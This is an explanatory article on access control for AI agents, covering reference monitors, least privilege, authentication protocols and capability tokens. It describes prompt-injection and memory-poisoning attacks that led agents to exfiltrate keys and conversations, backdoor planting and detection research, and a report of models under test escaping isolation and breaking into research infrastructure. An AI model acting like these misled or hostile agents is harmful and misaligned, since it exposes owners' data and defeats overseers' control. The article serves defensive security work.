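# Access control for AI agents with untrusted or adversarial components

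## What access control decides, and who may be asking

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may reach protected resources, such as files, databases and tools, and what they may do with them. The problem arose in the 1960s, when several users began to share one computer, and most of the basic ideas date from the following decade. Companies now apply those ideas to AI. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model. Many access requests also now come from agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step, and an agent's owner often cannot predict what it will request.

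### The parts of a decision

An access decision has four parts. The requester is the program that requests access, and the resource is what it requests access to. The policy states which operations each requester may perform on each resource. The reference monitor checks every request against the policy, and the requester must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor.

Suppose that a company has trained a new model whose weights fill 1 TB, and that it sets an agent to test the model. The agent must send questions to the model and read the scores that the answers earn. It must never copy the weights. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the United States Air Force, laid out policies of this kind as a matrix, with a row for each requester, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. For the model test, the matrix could look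 like this:

| | Query interface | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agent | send questions | read | nothing |
| Serving program | receive questions, send answers | nothing | read |
| Scoring program | read answers | write | nothing |

The serving program runs the model, so it has to read the weights. Locking them away from every program would make the test impossible.

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. His example of failure was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system's supervisor, which mostly ran with the register's checks switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would fail the size requirement, because it and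 its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

The same requirement is a reason not to use a language model as the monitor, an option that is appealing when policies are vague. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, argues that no specification exists for what such a monitor should allow after a given history of events. Without a specification, nobody can prove that the monitor applies the policy consistently, and an attacker can write inputs that exploit the gaps in its reasoning.

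### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that requester may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the two terms separately. In the model test, the agent might prove its identity with a credential, meaning a key, password or token that shows who it is or what it may do. The monitor then looks up the agent's row in the matrix. Correct authentication does not fix a bad policy, so if that row wrongly lets the agent read the weights, the agent can still copy them. Anderson confined the reference monitor to authorisation and assumed that some other mechanism had already identified every user.

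Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that access policies follow the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires, so that an accident or error does less damage. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses a calendar to show how far current agents are from this. A user who wants an agent to add one event has to give it access to the whole calendar, which also lets it read and change every other event. An agent asked to find time for a meeting might delete another event to make room. The AC4A system instead grants permission for a specific action on a specific resource, such as creating events on one particular day, and blocks any call that the agent's permissions do not cover. Sharma and Grossman still call access control "necessary but insufficient". For example, an agent that may read only this week's events can infer some of next week's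 if an entry includes the word "weekly".

Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that agents undermine this assumption because the permissions an agent needs depend on a plan it has not yet made. An agent writing a report could draft it from approved records on the local machine or send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still too broad, because the agent could write the report without disclosing the records. The model test is an easier case because the task is narrow and the designers know it beforehand.

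Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss indirect power. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot reach sensitive data themselves but can approve another program's access to it. If the testing agent could approve changes to the serving program, the "nothing" entry in its row would offer little protection.

Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of the identity it runs under, without presenting anything for the particular request. Suppose a researcher starts the testing agent from her own account, which can read the directory that holds the weights. The agent can then open the weights file just by naming it. The operating system allows the request because the researcher may read the file, even though nothing in the test called for it. Unix and Windows ordinarily work this way. Ambient authority also makes it easy to turn an agent into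 a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own.

### What an agent is made of

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens inside a typical agent. When an event arrives, such as a message from the user, the harness (the ordinary code around the model) gathers the conversation so far, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model as text. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out any request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a step limit.

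The model therefore only produces text, and the harness acts on it, often with credentials that the harness holds. The harness seems a natural place for access checks only if those checks are protected from the code that processes input. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to an operating system kernel and the model to an untrusted user, but this overstates the separation in current products. In all four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), the code that controls file access has the same privileges as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input code may also reach the file checks. A harness like that is part of the requester, so the reference monitor has to sit outside it.

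Tools often come from third parties. Agents like OpenClaw can install "skills", packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones.

Attackers can also reach an agent through its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides memory into the active conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. An attack can keep affecting the agent through anything that persists. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the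 attacker's server. Messages from other agents pose a similar problem because they also arrive as text. An agent needs some rule for when to follow a peer and when to follow only the program that coordinates the work.

Pirch and colleagues found that each of the four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single text for the model. Prompt injection exploits this mixture. An attacker puts instructions into data that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore trusts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. It generally does not trust tools, and it makes no assumptions about the model, good or bad.

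### Why nobody can vet a model by reading it

Anderson also worried that a programmer could hide a trap door in an operating system. He proposed concentrating the security functions in a few modules, to be written in a secure environment by people with clearances. Reviewers can read what each line of ordinary code does, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, none of which has a meaning that a reviewer could check in isolation. An attacker also needs little influence over training to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches the model into behaviour its owner did not ask for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites a finding that around 250 poisoned documents are enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

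Better inspection tools may not fully solve this. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain training methods, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses.

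*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves a stronger kind of undetectability for deep networks. The first layer of each network is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The trainer generates this matrix together with a secret vector *z*. Adding *z* to any input *x* barely changes the network's output. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is roughly √(*m*/*n*), which limits how well any test can tell them apart, whatever its computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer's advantage over anyone who lacks *z* in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*). If *n* is 100 times *m*, a test's advantage is at most about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the exponential term in the trainer's advantage is 2^100.

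The theorem covers only networks with that fixed first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The language models inside agents do not have this form, and a pair of inputs with nearly equal outputs is very different from a phrase that makes an agent copy files. The theorem still rules out a general test that would find every backdoor in every network.

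*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result in the other direction for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a training procedure can install a trigger rule from such examples, the same procedure can be used to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore recover the rule, and a secret key does not prevent this. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the result. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which somebody who does not yet suspect one is unlikely to have. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write directly into the weights.

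Attempts to find backdoors by reading a model's weights have partly succeeded. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) often picks out part of the trigger phrase as the top candidate from a vocabulary of 49,152 word pieces, without running the model. An attacker who knows which statistic the method uses can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tried a language model as the reviewer. The reviewer found the type of backdoor that the first method targets when all of a small model had been retrained. It found none in a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model without changing its original weights, and it missed most other kinds of hidden rule. Tools like these may catch a careless attacker, but protection for the weights has to work even if the agent's model is compromised.

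### Five adversaries

The adversaries a guard may face differ mainly in how much they already have. The table lists them from the furthest from the protected thing to the closest.

| Adversary | What it has | Question for a guard in the model test |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No valid credential | Does this request come with a valid credential at all? |
| Credential thief | A copy of someone else's credential | Is the program using this credential the one that received it? |
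| Dishonest insider | A valid identity of its own in the protocol | Is this participant passing off another's messages or rights as its own? |
| Misled requester | The authority of an authorised program, which hostile input is steering | Does this request serve the test, or something the agent has just read? |
| Hostile requester | The authority of an authorised program that itself works against the owner | What is the worst this agent could do with everything it may reach? |

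Authentication can keep out an outsider, and a well-designed protocol can stop a credential thief or a dishonest insider from impersonating the testing agent. Neither helps when the requester is genuine but has been misled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through "ping", a network command that the agent's rules allowed without human approval.

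The same holds for a hostile requester, which may work against the owner because of a backdoor, malicious code or misaligned goals. It can also look for weaknesses over a long period, without waiting for text from an attacker. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 models under test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to solve the tests, and no outsider directed them.

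Anderson had already distinguished attackers outside a system from malicious users with legitimate access. At the time, the Air Force dealt with malicious users by clearing every user for the most secret data on the machine, which removed the threat "by definition". Anderson proposed the reference monitor for systems where clearing every user was impossible.

More recently, Wei and Xiong have graded adversaries by what they control: the text an agent reads, the descriptions of its tools, a peer agent, a service that executes its calls, or the model. An adversary who controls the text or the tool descriptions produces a misled requester, and one who controls the model produces a hostile requester. A malicious peer agent is a dishonest insider. A compromised service is harder to classify because it could be a tool inside the requester or the guardian of the resource. Their scale omits outsiders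 and credential thieves, who remain a problem for any real system.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, but no others. Wei and Xiong prove that hostile data cannot widen an agent's authority, provided that grants arrive over a signed channel and a monitor checks every effect. Their proof does not cover covert leaks by a compromised model. Published standards specify what a conforming product must do, which may differ from what products on the market do. A successful hardware attack shows that the tested chip is vulnerable to that attack, but a failed one shows much less. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems, observing that when a team finds nothing, the system's security is still unknown. Benchmarks have a related weakness because they measure how often a fixed set of attacks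 succeeds, while a real attacker can adapt. An incident report can establish that a failure happened in a working system, but seldom how common such failures are.

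## What mutual authentication and challenge-response prove

A program that proves its identity by sending a password reveals the password each time. Anyone who records the message can send it again later, which is called a replay attack. Challenge-response authentication prevents replay by requiring a different answer every time. It usually relies on public-key cryptography, in which each program has a secret key and a matching public key. The program signs messages with its secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only a holder of the secret key can produce one.

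### A random number and a signed answer

Suppose that the serving program in the model test receives a connection from a program that claims to be the testing agent. The check has four steps:

1. The serving program chooses a random number that it has never used before and sends it as a challenge.
2. The agent signs the number together with the names of both programs, and returns the signature.
3. The serving program uses the agent's public key to check the signature, and checks that it covers the right number and names.
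4. The serving program discards the number, so a second copy of the same answer is useless.

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, called such a challenge number a nonce, meaning "used only once". An eavesdropper who has recorded old answers has only signatures on old numbers. If nonces are random and 128 bits long, and the eavesdropper has a billion recordings, the chance that the next challenge matches one of them is about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, explained that if an answer depends on a number nobody had seen before the challenge, the answer must be more recent than the challenge.

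A nonce protects only the message that contains it. Burrows and colleagues found a flaw that illustrates this in an early protocol for connecting clients to servers in Andrew, a distributed computing system. The client and server exchanged nonces correctly in the first three messages. In the fourth, the server sent a new encryption key for the session, but the message contained nothing that the client could recognise as fresh. An intruder could replace this message with the fourth message of an old session, making the client use an old key that the intruder might since have obtained. Adding the client's nonce to the fourth message fixes the problem.

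Some protocols, such as the login protocol Kerberos, use the current time instead of a challenge, which can save a message. The security of Kerberos then depends on clocks that agree to within a few minutes, and the receiver has to keep a record of recent messages to reject copies that arrive within that window. According to Burrows and colleagues, implementations at the time did not always keep this record.

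### Checking both sides

The agent also needs to check the serving program's identity, since an impostor could collect the test questions or return false answers. In mutual authentication, each side proves its identity to the other. Each side usually learns the other's public key from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Programs must get the authority's own public key reliably because, as Needham and Schroeder pointed out, an intruder who can plant a false key for the authority can impersonate the authority.

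TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally authenticates only the server. In mutual TLS the server also demands a certificate from the client. With TLS 1.3, the current version, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The client sends a random number and a temporary public value, and the server replies with its own. From the two temporary values, both sides compute keys that encrypt the rest of the session.
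2. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the record of all messages so far. It also requests the client's certificate.
3. The client checks both, then sends its own certificate and a signature over the record, which has grown in the meantime.
4. Each side also sends a checksum of the record, computed with the session's keys, which exposes any tampering.

Both signatures cover both random numbers, which therefore serve as nonces. The client's signature also covers the server's certificate, so a dishonest server cannot reuse it to log in elsewhere as the client. An older protocol lacked such a safeguard, and nobody published the resulting attack for 17 years.

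### An attack by a registered participant

In the public-key protocol that Needham and Schroeder proposed in 1978, a program proves its identity by decrypting a number and returning it. Anyone can encrypt a message with the program's public key, but only that program can decrypt it. Let A be the testing agent, B the serving program, and S a trusted server that hands out public keys. A chooses the nonce Na, and B chooses Nb.

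| Message | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to S | The names A and B |
| 2 | S to A | B's public key and name, signed by S |
| 3 | A to B | Na and the name A, encrypted for B |
| 4 | B to S | The names B and A |
| 5 | S to B | A's public key and name, signed by S |
| 6 | B to A | Na and Nb, encrypted for A |
| 7 | A to B | Nb, encrypted for B |

Only B can read message 3, so when Na comes back in message 6, A concludes that it is talking to B. Only A can read message 6, so when Nb comes back in message 7, B concludes that it is talking to A.

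Messages 2 and 5 contain nothing fresh. Denning and Sacco noticed in 1981 that an intruder could replay an old one and pass off a public key whose secret half had leaked. Timestamps solve that problem. The flaw in messages 3, 6 and 7 is harder to see. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, considered an intruder, I, who can intercept messages but is also an ordinary user with a valid key. In the model test, I might be an outside analysis service that the agent contacts for legitimate reasons. I then runs two sessions at once:

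1. A opens a session with I by sending Na and the name A, encrypted for I.
2. I decrypts this, encrypts it again for B, and sends it to B in A's name.
3. B replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for A. I intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
4. I forwards the reply to A, unchanged, as though it were I's own.
5. A finds Na in it, as it should, and returns Nb to I, encrypted for I.
6. I decrypts Nb, encrypts it for B and sends it on.

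B now accepts I as A. I did this without A's secret key, because A decrypted the one message that I could not read. Some designers had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages, which makes the attack worse because I knows both. Lowe observed that if B is a bank, I can ask it in A's name to transfer £1000 to I's account. In the model test, I could query the unreleased model with the testing agent's permissions.

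The repair adds B's name to message 6, which becomes B, Na and Nb, encrypted for A. When I forwards this message, A sees B's name where I's should be and stops.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe then examined both versions with FDR, a program that searches for sequences of events that violate a specification. The original protocol authenticated the responder, since A never accepted a session with B unless B had taken part, but it did not authenticate the initiator. FDR found no attack on the repaired version in a system with one initiator and one responder, each limited to a single run. Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

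Those results assume that encryption is perfect. If an intruder could change the name B to I inside an encrypted message without decrypting it, the repair would be useless. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the repaired protocol is also secure with real encryption, provided the encryption is suitably strong.

### What the earlier analysis assumed

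Burrows and colleagues had analysed the original protocol in 1989 using formal rules, now known as BAN logic, for deriving what each party is entitled to believe after each message. They concluded that A and B would share secrets that each could attribute to the other. They noticed the problem with old public keys but missed the impersonation.

Their derivation assumes, among other things, that Nb is a secret between A and B, so whoever returns it to B must be A. During the attack, A gives Nb to the attacker, I, thinking the attacker chose it. This makes the assumption false, so the conclusion no longer follows.

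Lowe called the earlier proof incorrect, which is fair if the proof was meant to cover any network with a hostile user on it. But Burrows and colleagues had written that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", and they remarked that a dishonest party could reveal its keys. Their logic allowed for hostile intruders on the network, but not for one with a valid identity. An agent that talks to third-party tools and other agents meets many programs with valid identities.

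### Relays and willing accomplices

In a relay attack, the intruder only passes messages on, without having to decrypt and re-encrypt them as Lowe's intruder did. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio described this attack in 1987 in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* and named it "mafia fraud". The name refers to a remark by Adi Shamir, whose identification protocol lets a card prove that it knows a secret without revealing anything about the secret. Shamir had told a journalist that he could use the protocol in a mafia-owned store a million times without risk of impersonation.

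In their example, Alice pays at a restaurant whose owner has a radio link to an accomplice at a jeweller's shop. The jeweller's terminal sends a challenge to the accomplice's fake card, which relays it to the restaurant. The restaurant's terminal passes the challenge to Alice's card and sends the answer back. The jeweller then sells a diamond to the accomplice in Alice's name. Nobody has learned anything about her secret. Nonces do not prevent the attack, because her card answers the jeweller's fresh challenge in real time.

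Many people suggested mutual identification as a remedy. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems*, Bengio, Brassard and colleagues (1991) replied that the accomplices can forward messages in both directions just as easily. This is true when the two checks are separate, since the restaurant can identify itself honestly to Alice's card and still relay the jeweller's challenges. But if Alice's card signs the verifier's name along with the challenge, the attack fails because the jeweller receives an answer addressed to the restaurant. TLS 1.3 provides this protection because the client's signature covers the server's certificate. A relay can still sit between the agent and its intended server, but it can only forward encrypted traffic.

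Naming the verifier does not help when the owner of the key takes part in the fraud. In what Bengio and colleagues called "terrorist fraud", a traveller at a border passes a customs officer's questions by radio to an accomplice abroad, who answers with a genuine key. The officer admits the traveller under the accomplice's name. The accomplice keeps the key throughout and can stop helping at any time. Desmedt and colleagues described a simpler fraud, in which Alice rents out her secret to another woman. While that woman travels as Alice, border records give Alice an alibi for a crime at home.

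One defence is to block communication during the exchange. Bengio and colleagues proposed doing this by keeping the card in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Another defence is distance bounding, which Brands and Chaum proposed in 1993. The verifier sends a series of one-bit challenges and times each reply. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a reply from a device one metre away can arrive in about 7 nanoseconds, too soon for a distant device to match. The timed rounds are too short for cryptography, so the device replies with bits it has already prepared, and a slower step ties those bits to its secret key. Someone who has to guess every bit succeeds with probability 2^(−*m*) after *m* rounds, which is less than one in a billion for 30 rounds.

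Distance bounding stops mafia fraud but left terrorist fraud an open problem, because a distant owner can give the prepared bits to a helper near the verifier. Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, tried to deter owners from doing this by making them risk exposing their secret key. The owner's device turns the key into two strings of bits that together reveal it. In each round, the verifier's challenge determines which string the next bit must come from. The verifier sees only one bit of each pair, which is meant to reveal nothing about the key. To be ready for every challenge, a helper needs both strings and could then work out the key.

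That discourages only an owner who wants to keep the key. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) places terrorist fraud between mafia fraud and disclosure of the key, and its security definition covers only help that is "non-transferable". If the owner hands over the key itself, no protocol can distinguish the new holder from the old one. Distance bounding is also of little use to agents that connect over the internet. Network delays routinely vary by a millisecond, in which light travels 300 km, so timing cannot show which machine in a data centre sent an answer.

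### What the verifier knows when the run succeeds

A successful run of a challenge-response protocol proves that someone able to use the secret key answered after the verifier sent its challenge. If the protocol includes the right names, the run also proves that the answer was meant for this verifier. Bengio and colleagues quote an earlier remark that such a system "is identifying the key rather than the individual". The run does not show which program asked for the signature, or why.

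In *Two Facets of Authentication*, Abadi (1998) distinguishes between using authentication to assign responsibility and using it to give credit. A file server that receives a request to delete a file needs to know who is responsible for the request, meaning whose authority is behind it. The organiser of a contest needs to know who deserves credit for the winning entry. A protocol can be adequate for one of these purposes but not the other.

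Burrows and colleagues found an example in a draft of X.509, the standard for the certificates TLS uses. In its protocols, senders encrypted private data and then signed the result. An attacker could intercept a message, replace the signature with their own, and appear to be the source of data they had never read. Signing the data before encrypting it prevents this.

The model test requires authentication to establish both responsibility and credit. The serving program decides whether to answer a query based on who is responsible for it. The final score is supposed to describe one particular model, so that model must deserve credit for the answers. If the serving program secretly forwarded the questions to a better model and signed the answers, every signature would be valid, but the score would be wrong.

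Abadi also warned against taking "proof of possession" literally. A user's smart card may vouch for a temporary key that a workstation generated, and the workstation then signs the user's name with that key. Under the protocol, this counts as proof that the user possesses the key, even though the user and the card may never have had access to it.

When an agent's model requests a query to the unreleased model, the harness opens a mutual TLS connection, signs the handshake with its secret key and sends the query. Keeping the key out of the model's reach is sensible, since an attacker could trick the model into revealing any key it can read. But the serving program receives the same certificate whether the query was part of the model's plan, came from an instruction hidden in a document, or came from a third-party skill running inside the harness. Signing every query separately would give the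 owner a reliable log of what the harness sent, but not of what prompted each query.

Needham and Schroeder assumed in 1978 that "each principal has a secure environment in which to compute", such as a personal computer or a secure shared operating system. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined do not meet this assumption because their file checks are not isolated from hostile input.

### The five adversaries after mutual authentication

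An outsider has no key and so cannot answer the challenge, even with recordings of earlier sessions. The outsider can still block or delay messages, because authentication does not keep a connection available.

A thief cannot reuse a recorded handshake, but can use a copied secret key for as long as verifiers accept its certificate. Short-lived certificates limit the damage by shortening that period. Storing the key in hardware that signs on request but never releases it protects against copying. Bengio and colleagues already proposed this idea in the form of tamper-proof cards whose secrets even their owners would not know. Sender-constrained tokens extend the same protection to permissions, because they work only together with a private key. However, a thief who breaks into the harness can have the hardware sign whatever the thief needs while the break-in lasts, without copying the key.

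Protocols whose messages name the right parties in the right places stop a dishonest insider from impersonating the testing agent, but the insider can still make requests for others under its own identity. If the analysis service has permission to read some of the test records, it can fetch them for a customer who lacks that permission, and the server will log an ordinary request from the service.

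A misled requester passes every check because its key and certificate are genuine. A hostile requester passes too, and what it can do depends on which part is hostile. A hostile model inside an honest harness can only ask for actions, which the harness can refuse, but a hostile harness can use the key for anything. It can also commit terrorist fraud by answering challenges for a program elsewhere, even if the key never leaves its hardware. With remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine loaded, the verifier can check whether the harness is the expected one, but not whether the model has the expected goals.

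### If someone can forge signatures

All of these guarantees assume that nobody can forge a signature or work out a secret key from a public one. Needham and Schroeder assumed that keys could withstand cryptanalysis, and Burrows and colleagues set weaknesses in encryption aside. AI systems have since made this assumption less safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system.

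On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. Three days before the announcement, the US government had urged organisations to adopt those standards as soon as possible. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies issued, supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due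 to finish sooner.

The statement of 5 December does not name the algorithms, so operators of mutual TLS cannot tell from it whether their certificates are at risk. If they are, the nonce offers only partial protection. To forge an agent's answer to a challenge, an attacker has to produce the signature while the server is waiting. But a certificate contains no nonce, so an attacker could spend months forging one that assigns the testing agent's name to the attacker's own key, and then answer every challenge correctly. Issuing new certificates with post-quantum signatures does not prevent this until servers also stop accepting the old kind.

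## What capability tokens guarantee, and what their holder can still do

Once the serving program has authenticated the testing agent, it still has to determine what the agent may do. It could look up the agent's name in an access list, or the agent could present a capability token, which is unforgeable and permits its holder to take specific actions on a named resource. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966 for computers that ran several programs at once. In such a system, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. The program picks one by its position in the list, as in "write to number 3", but it cannot edit the list or invent an entry.

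Both methods can represent the permission matrix from the model test. An access list is the column for one resource, and a capability list is the row for one requester. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued that the two are not equivalent, because the matrix leaves out how requesters refer to resources and how permissions change over time. An accident with billing records in the 1970s illustrates why it matters how requesters refer to a resource.

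### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX.

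The same directory held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, before SYSX existed, and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Hardy considered making the compiler refuse file names in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. He also considered making it refuse the name BILL, but then programmers would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some programs soon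 needed more than two kinds of authority, and some of that authority did not concern files.

Hardy left it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Suppose each file has its own list, and the compiler is on the list for STAT but not for BILL. BILL is now safe, but a user can name STAT as the file for debugging output, and the operating system will let the compiler write there. Every file the compiler needs to write remains exposed to everyone who can run the compiler.

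In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. A user without a capability for BILL or STAT cannot pass one to the compiler, so the compiler does not need to check file names.

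*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) points out that Unix supports both styles. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` needs no other access, although Unix still gives it the user's full authority.

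The model test could also contain a confused deputy. The scoring program is allowed to write to the scores file, and the testing agent is only allowed to read it. If the scoring program lets the agent choose its log file by name, the agent can name the scores file, and the program will write to it. If the program instead requires a token that grants write access to the log file, the agent cannot substitute the scores file, because it has no write token for that file.

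### Four ways to obtain a reference

The object-capability model applies this idea to every part of a program. Each component, or object, holds references to other objects and can affect them only by sending messages along those references, so each reference is a capability. An object can obtain one in four ways:

1. By initial conditions: it held the reference when the system started. The owner might start the agent with a reference to the query interface.
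2. By parenthood: it created the other object. An agent that creates a scratch file gets the only reference to it.
3. By endowment: its creator gave it the reference at creation. The agent might start a helper program and give it the scratch file.
4. By introduction: an object that already held references to both sent it one in a message. The agent might later send the helper its reference to the query interface.

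Miller and Shapiro summed up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path of references connects the agent to the weights, no series of messages can create one.

The guarantee fails if a program can reach an object any other way. C++ does not satisfy the model because a program can turn an ordinary number into a memory address, and Java does not because unconnected objects can communicate through shared variables. An agent with an unrestricted command line can similarly bypass the rules by opening files by name.

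### Building a macaroon

When the requester and the resource are on different machines, no shared operating system can protect the list of capabilities, so the token needs cryptographic protection. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds such tokens from a keyed hash, which turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Without the key, nobody can compute the value for a new message, and the value does not reveal the key.

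Suppose the owner wants to let the testing agent query one model, M7, at most 500 times in the 30 minutes before 14:30. The serving program has a secret root key, K, and builds the token line by line. H is the keyed hash, with the key written first.

| Line in the token | Signature after adding it |
|---|---|
| A random identifier | s0 = H(K, identifier) |
| model = M7 | s1 = H(s0, "model = M7") |
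| operation = query | s2 = H(s1, "operation = query") |
| time < 14:30 | s3 = H(s2, "time < 14:30") |
| calls ≤ 500 | s4 = H(s3, "calls ≤ 500") |

The agent receives the five lines in plain text and the last signature, s4, but not K or the earlier signatures. At each request, the serving program recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s4, and checks that the request satisfies all four restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. They measured 2.8 microseconds for one keyed hash on a server of the time, so the chain's five hashes take about 14 microseconds.

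Suppose the agent wants a helper program to run part of the test, but only until 14:10. It computes s5 = H(s4, "time < 14:10") and gives the helper the longer text with s5, keeping s4 to itself. The agent can do this without contacting the serving program. The helper cannot delete the new caveat without s4, which it cannot work out from s5. Similarly, the agent cannot remove "operation = query" without s1. Adding "time < 18:00" would not help the helper, because a request has to satisfy every caveat.

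The serving program has to count calls to enforce the limit of 500, because the hashes cannot do so by themselves. It must count calls made with the token, its copies and any tokens derived from it toward the same limit. Otherwise, ten copies would allow 5,000 calls.

A macaroon also permits everything that its caveats do not exclude. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Old tokens might not prohibit deletion, since reading was once the only operation. Birgisson and colleagues recommend that the service refuse the new operation to holders of old tokens, or that tokens specify a version of the service. In the model test, a token without the line "operation = query" could let its holder download weights if somebody added a download function.

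A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as an approval service that confirms throughout a test that it may continue. Whoever adds this caveat creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token, one for the approval service and one for the serving program. The approval service decrypts its copy, checks the approval, and uses the key to build a second macaroon, which might be valid for one minute. The serving program decrypts the other copy to verify this second macaroon. Before sending the request, the agent hashes the two macaroons' signatures together, so a fraudulent service that receives the second macaroon cannot use it with a different token.

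### Chains that do not need the issuer's secret

A program needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and any program with that key can also create new ones. An owner who wants ten separate services to accept the same token must therefore trust each of them with the power to issue tokens.

Public-key signatures avoid this problem. The issuer signs a statement that grants certain rights to the holder of a particular key. That holder can sign another statement that passes some of the rights to another key, and so on. A service needs only the first issuer's public key to check the whole chain.

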